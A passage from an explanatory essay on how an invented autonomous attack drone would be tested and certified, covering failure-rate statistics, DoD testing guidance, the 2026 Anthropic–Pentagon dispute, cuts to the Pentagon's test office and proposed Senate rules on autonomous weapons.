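A certificate can easily cover more than the trials did. A drone certified for "searching open country in daylight" might do well over stubble and badly over plowed earth. The comparison with soldiers can also mislead. Driving examiners rely on the fact that someone who passes in one car can drive another, but software may not transfer a skill so well, as the German experiments with thermal cameras showed. The guidebook also warns that judging performance can be subjective, particularly for tasks that involve complex decisions,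 and searching among farmers is such a task.

### Forecasting improvement

The guidebook's performance growth curves resemble reliability-growth models. Testers apply the curves to major failures, minor failures, losses of control and incorrect decisions to estimate when the system will be good enough.

In a common version, the total number of failures after t flights follows

N = a × t^b

where b is below 1 if the system is improving. Suppose the drone had failed 20 times by flight 100 and 40 times by flight 400. The failures doubled while the flights quadrupled, so b is 0.5 and N is 2√t. The current failure rate is the slope of that curve, 1/√t, which was 10 percent at flight 100 and 5 percent at flight 400. If the pattern continues, the rate will reach 2 percent at flight 2,500 and 1 percent at flight 10,000.

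That forecast is useful to a program manager. A manager who needs a 1 percent failure rate and can afford another thousand flights should redesign the drone rather than keep patching it. But the forecast, like those of other growth models, is weak evidence about the latest version, the one the commander receives. The guidebook adds that most such models ignore changes in the environment. If launcher crews start using netting at flight 401, the curve from the first 400 flights is no longer a useful forecast.

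The curve can also hide the failures that matter most. If 38 of the 40 failures were missed launchers and two were attacks on tractors, the total may fall, but two wrong attacks are far too few to show whether such attacks are becoming rarer.

### What operational testers have to check

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets separate rules for operational testers, who must keep an independent set of test data that shares no examples with the developers' data and that the developers never see. The test set must represent real operations and include both ordinary and unfamiliar examples, and it should grow over time.

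Keeping test cases hidden stops developers from tuning the software to them, but the cases become less useful as testers report failures. Once developers have seen a failed case and fixed the software, passing that case is little evidence that the software can handle cases they haven't seen.

The manual requires testers to assess how well users can predict and interpret what the system does, including when it leaves its expected operating envelope. Testers must also assess whether users notice and react to unexpected behavior. Once the drone loses its link, nobody can react, so the commander's ability to predict its behavior before launch matters more. Testers could measure that ability by describing 30 missions to a group of officers, asking which ones the drone would handle, and comparing their answers with the trial results.

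The Department of Defense manual leaves testers to decide how much testing is enough. It suggests measuring how far the test data differ from the training data and how closely they match the real environment. Its procedures focus on supervised learning, in which developers train software on labeled examples, as they would for the drone's target recognition. They will not cover generative AI or reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards, until test methods for these mature. A drone that used a generative model to interpret a scene would still have to meet the general testing rules of the directive on autonomous weapons, but its testers would have much less guidance.

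### A statement for the drone

After all this, the commander might receive one page. The drone and its figures are invented.

| Part | What the commander reads |
|---|---|
| Task and conditions | Software version 4.2 searches for one model of launcher in daylight and clear air, over open or lightly wooded farmland, with the launchers uncovered. One drone flies at a time. |
| Missed targets | The drone missed 12 launchers in 300 flights. Its miss rate is below 7 percent, at 95 percent confidence. |
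| Wrong attacks | The drone made no wrong attack in 600 staged encounters with tractors, trucks and friendly vehicles. The rate is below 0.5 percent per encounter, at 95 percent confidence. |
| Proved limits | The drone stays inside its search square and stops searching after ten minutes, provided that the wind stays below 12 meters per second and the position error below 20 meters. |
| Untested conditions | Night, fog, snow, smoke, netting, decoys, and several drones at once. Nobody has a failure rate for these. |
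| Assumptions | The vehicles in the square resemble those in the trials. Each encounter counts as a separate trial. The testers recognized every failure. |
| What voids the statement | A change to the software or camera, a move to another region or season, false satellite signals, a report of a new disguise or an altered civilian vehicle, or a confirmed wrong attack. |

The figure for wrong attacks is per encounter because the commander knows more than the testers about how many vehicles are in the square. Over empty country, 40 missions might meet four vehicles that the drone should spare, so the upper bound is an average of 0.02 wrong attacks over all 40 missions. Near a village, with three such vehicles in view on every mission, the same 40 missions involve 120 encounters, and the upper bound rises to 0.6. The commander therefore has to accept 30 times as much risk near the village, with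 the same drone and the same test record.

The bound also depends on the assumption that encounters are independent. Suppose the testers staged ten encounters a day for 60 days. If outcomes on the same day had a correlation of only 0.1, the 600 encounters would provide as much information as about 316 independent ones, and the bound would rise to almost 1 percent.

An officer who reads, with "95 percent confidence", that a drone's rate of wrong attacks is "below 0.5 percent" could easily misunderstand both figures. The officer might take 95 percent as the chance that the mission will go well, and 0.5 percent as a measured rate, although the drone made no wrong attack in the trials and its true rate may be far lower. It would be plainer to say that a drone that made a wrong attack in more than one encounter in 200 would very probably have made one in the trials.

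Many testers and statisticians would like commanders to receive a page like this, written by people who did not build the drone, and to keep to its limits. But the enemy can affect how much of the fighting falls within those limits. In the earlier example, launcher crews adapted until only 20 percent of launchers were in the open. The page would still be accurate, but it would cover only one launcher in five. A commander whose soldiers are under rocket fire may use the drone against the others anyway.

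### The argument for fielding sooner

Advocates of rapid fielding conclude that the military should send the drone to the front and learn there. It would face the enemy's real netting rather than a tester's version, and Waymo's taxi service gathered experience far faster than any test fleet could. *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (Breaking Defense, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth justified his 2025 reorganization of the Pentagon's test office partly on the grounds that redundant functions there were hindering the department's ability to deploy the best systems rapidly.

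Delay can certainly cost lives. Suppose enemy launchers kill four soldiers a month whom the drone would have saved. A three-month trial then costs 12 lives. If the trial has a one-in-four chance of exposing a flaw that would otherwise kill 20 people, it saves five lives on average, and the commander should have the drone now. If thousands of drones share the software and the flaw would kill 100 people, the trial saves 25, and testing first is better. Long trials are therefore easier to justify for a weapon that the military will use in large numbers. (The sum also treats all deaths alike, although delay mostly endangers soldiers and a wrong attack may kill civilians, who had no part in the decision.)

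Militaries may not learn faster from combat than from testing, since a drone that explodes with its link cut leaves no record. Even good data may not help in time, as the Patriot failure at Dhahran showed. To learn from combat, militaries need footage of randomly chosen strikes, a fast way to update the software, and authority to ground the drones until it is updated.

Testing does not always slow a program down. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) compared Pentagon policy with the practices of leading companies that bring complex products to market quickly. Those companies involve testers early and test in repeated small rounds, practices largely missing from the Pentagon's policies for the two acquisition routes that account for most weapons spending. GAO made 13 recommendations. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. GAO listed all 13 as open, with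 some revisions not due until January 2028.

Testers who help shape a program early on may find it harder to judge it impartially at the end. The hidden data set offers some protection, because one group can advise the developers while another keeps the test data from them.

Task-based certification would also let the military field the drone for targets that an operator selects while its autonomous search is still in trials. Soldiers would get some of the protection without waiting for those trials to end. The military would learn from the flights how the camera and airframe perform at the front, but much less about how well the drone chooses targets for itself.

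### Whether to delegate at all

Critics hold that no test record justifies leaving lethal decisions to a machine in open conditions, where civilians move about and the enemy adapts. Their objection is partly about evidence, and that part is strong for a drone over a wartime village, where conditions will not stay as they were in the trials. It is weaker for a gun that defends a ship against missiles over open sea, where far fewer civilians and vehicles can wander into view.

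The AI developer Anthropic made a similar argument in early 2026, when the Pentagon wanted to use its models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic replied in a statement on February 26 that frontier AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons. It accepted that such weapons might prove critical to national defense, and said it had offered to help make the systems more reliable. Chief executive Dario Amodei added that without proper oversight such weapons could not exercise the judgment that trained troops show every day, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026).

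The quoted replies did not address reliability. Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, called Amodei a liar with a "God complex" who wanted to control the military personally. Earlier that day, spokesman Sean Parnell had said the department did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*. He also threatened to end the partnership if the company did not agree to all lawful uses.

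The two sides may have disagreed less about the technology than about who should set the limits. But the phrase "human involvement" is loose enough to cover a commander who chooses the area and launches the drone, even though the drone selects the target without human input.

Amodei's statement was about frontier systems in early 2026. It does not settle whether a small recognition program can safely identify one model of launcher, and better evidence could in principle answer it.

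Other critics believe that a person should make each decision to kill and answer for it, so they would object even to a drone that never made a mistake. A written statement can still make it clearer who is responsible. If the drone hits a tractor within the stated conditions, investigators can examine whether the testers' evidence was sound, and if it was operating outside them, in fog for example, they can ask why the commander sent it there.

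### Human soldiers have no failure rate either

Supporters of autonomous weapons sometimes reply that this holds machines to a higher standard than people. Armies don't put recruits through 600 staged encounters with tractors before issuing them rifles. People also make terrible mistakes, and a human was in charge of the Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado.

The reply is partly right, because a drone should not have to be perfect if the alternative is worse. But armies have trained millions of people and know roughly how recruits learn, tire and panic. Someone who can recognize a tractor will almost certainly recognize one with a cage on its roof, so nobody needs to test that. Armies have no comparable experience with a new version of a recognition program.

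Soldiers' mistakes are also less alike because soldiers differ in eyesight, experience and nerves, so a disguise that fools one may not fool another. Drones with the same software are likely to fail together, though engineers can correct all of them with one update. A soldier who is unsure can also wait, ask a question or refuse an order.

The fairest way to compare the drone with human operators is to give them the same task. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends human performance standards, which use trained operators' results as a benchmark. Suppose operators look at the drone's pictures and wrongly approve an attack in 2 percent of staged encounters. The drone would need 149 encounters without a wrong attack to show, at 95 percent confidence, that it does better. If operators err only once in a thousand encounters, it would need 2,995, so the benchmark makes the test easier only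 where operators err often.

The guidebook warns that suitable human standards may not exist, and that some need expert interpretation. Comparing a drone with people also covers only the conditions that both have faced. A drone that recognizes familiar vehicles better than tired operators do may still do worse than them when a tractor fitted with a cage first appears.

For the commander, the practical comparison is between the autonomous drone and whatever the brigade would use instead. An autonomous drone that sometimes attacks a tractor might kill fewer civilians than shelling the whole square, but more than a piloted drone with a more resistant link. Testers could help by measuring the alternatives in the same staged encounters.

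### Fewer people to check the evidence

To bound the failure rate, someone must decide what counts as a failure and whether the trials resembled war. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, oversees that work. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its civilian staff and drop every function that the law did not require or that duplicated work done elsewhere. He estimated that the changes would save $300 million a year, Breaking Defense reports.

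GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives the number of authorized civilian posts before and after the order.

| Civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Front office and unassigned | 17 | 8 | 8 |
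| **Total** | **89** | **30** | **45** |

The number of programs the office oversees also fell, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some had merged or ended, and the office decided it no longer needed to oversee others. Even with fewer programs, the staff cuts left nearly six for each civilian post in June 2025, compared with about three before.

The officers who assess individual programs told GAO that they had been assigned more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. They said this made it more likely that weapons would reach troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls". They also worried that the services might use a faster acquisition route to avoid some tests. A halt to a support contract disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months. These officers have an interest in a larger office, and they were warning of a risk, not reporting faulty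 weapons. But the risk is plausible, because reviewers with more programs have less time to check whether each one was tested in conditions that resembled combat.

Outsiders have also lost some of their ability to check. On July 30, 2026, the test office removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, found that the files were still on the Pentagon's website on August 17, and published its own copies. The Pentagon called the removal a proactive measure to strengthen operational security. POGO says it appears to break federal laws that require an unclassified annual report and public access to it. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) describes a protest letter from two Democratic members of Congress, Elizabeth Warren and Donald Norcross, who wrote that the reports help ensure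 the military fixes critical deficiencies.

The security argument has some merit, since an enemy who reads that a seeker fails in smoke will use smoke. But the office could put such details in a classified version and still publish the number of trials and failures. Without counts like the 45 successes in 54 drops of the Small Diameter Bomb II, nobody outside the government could calculate what level of reliability the trials support.

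### Proposed rules and a new command

In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved rules for autonomous weapons in its draft of the annual defense bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The rules would write the existing review of such weapons into law, set criteria for testing, and make the test office responsible for ensuring that the weapons work as anticipated in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. The Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

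The draft would require weapons to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or end an attack, and keep records of how they select targets. The commander's drone might not meet these requirements. Nobody can supervise it after the link drops, and the explosion would probably destroy its records unless it transmits them first. Compliance would depend largely on whether an automatic timer or boundary counts as a way to end an attack.

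The committee also wants a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. Such a repository could help a warning like the Israeli data on the Patriot's clock reach every unit that needed it. But it would also need a count of uneventful missions to yield failure rates.

These provisions were not yet law when POGO reviewed the bill on September 18. The House had passed its own version 216–212, the Senate bill had failed to reach the floor on a 50–46 vote, and the two chambers were about to start negotiations.

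The Pentagon is setting up its Autonomous Warfare Command. Hegseth wants it to have some of the powers of a military service, and a memo of November 30 calls for talks with Congress about authority to buy equipment. The memo says the defense secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. None of the milestones Vincent reports from the memo concerns testing.

A command that both buys drones and is responsible for their use in war will be under pressure to judge them ready. It will also be better placed than any single brigade to count missions across all units, film a random sample of strikes, and withdraw a statement about the drones' reliability from every unit on the day someone reports a tractor fitted with a cage.
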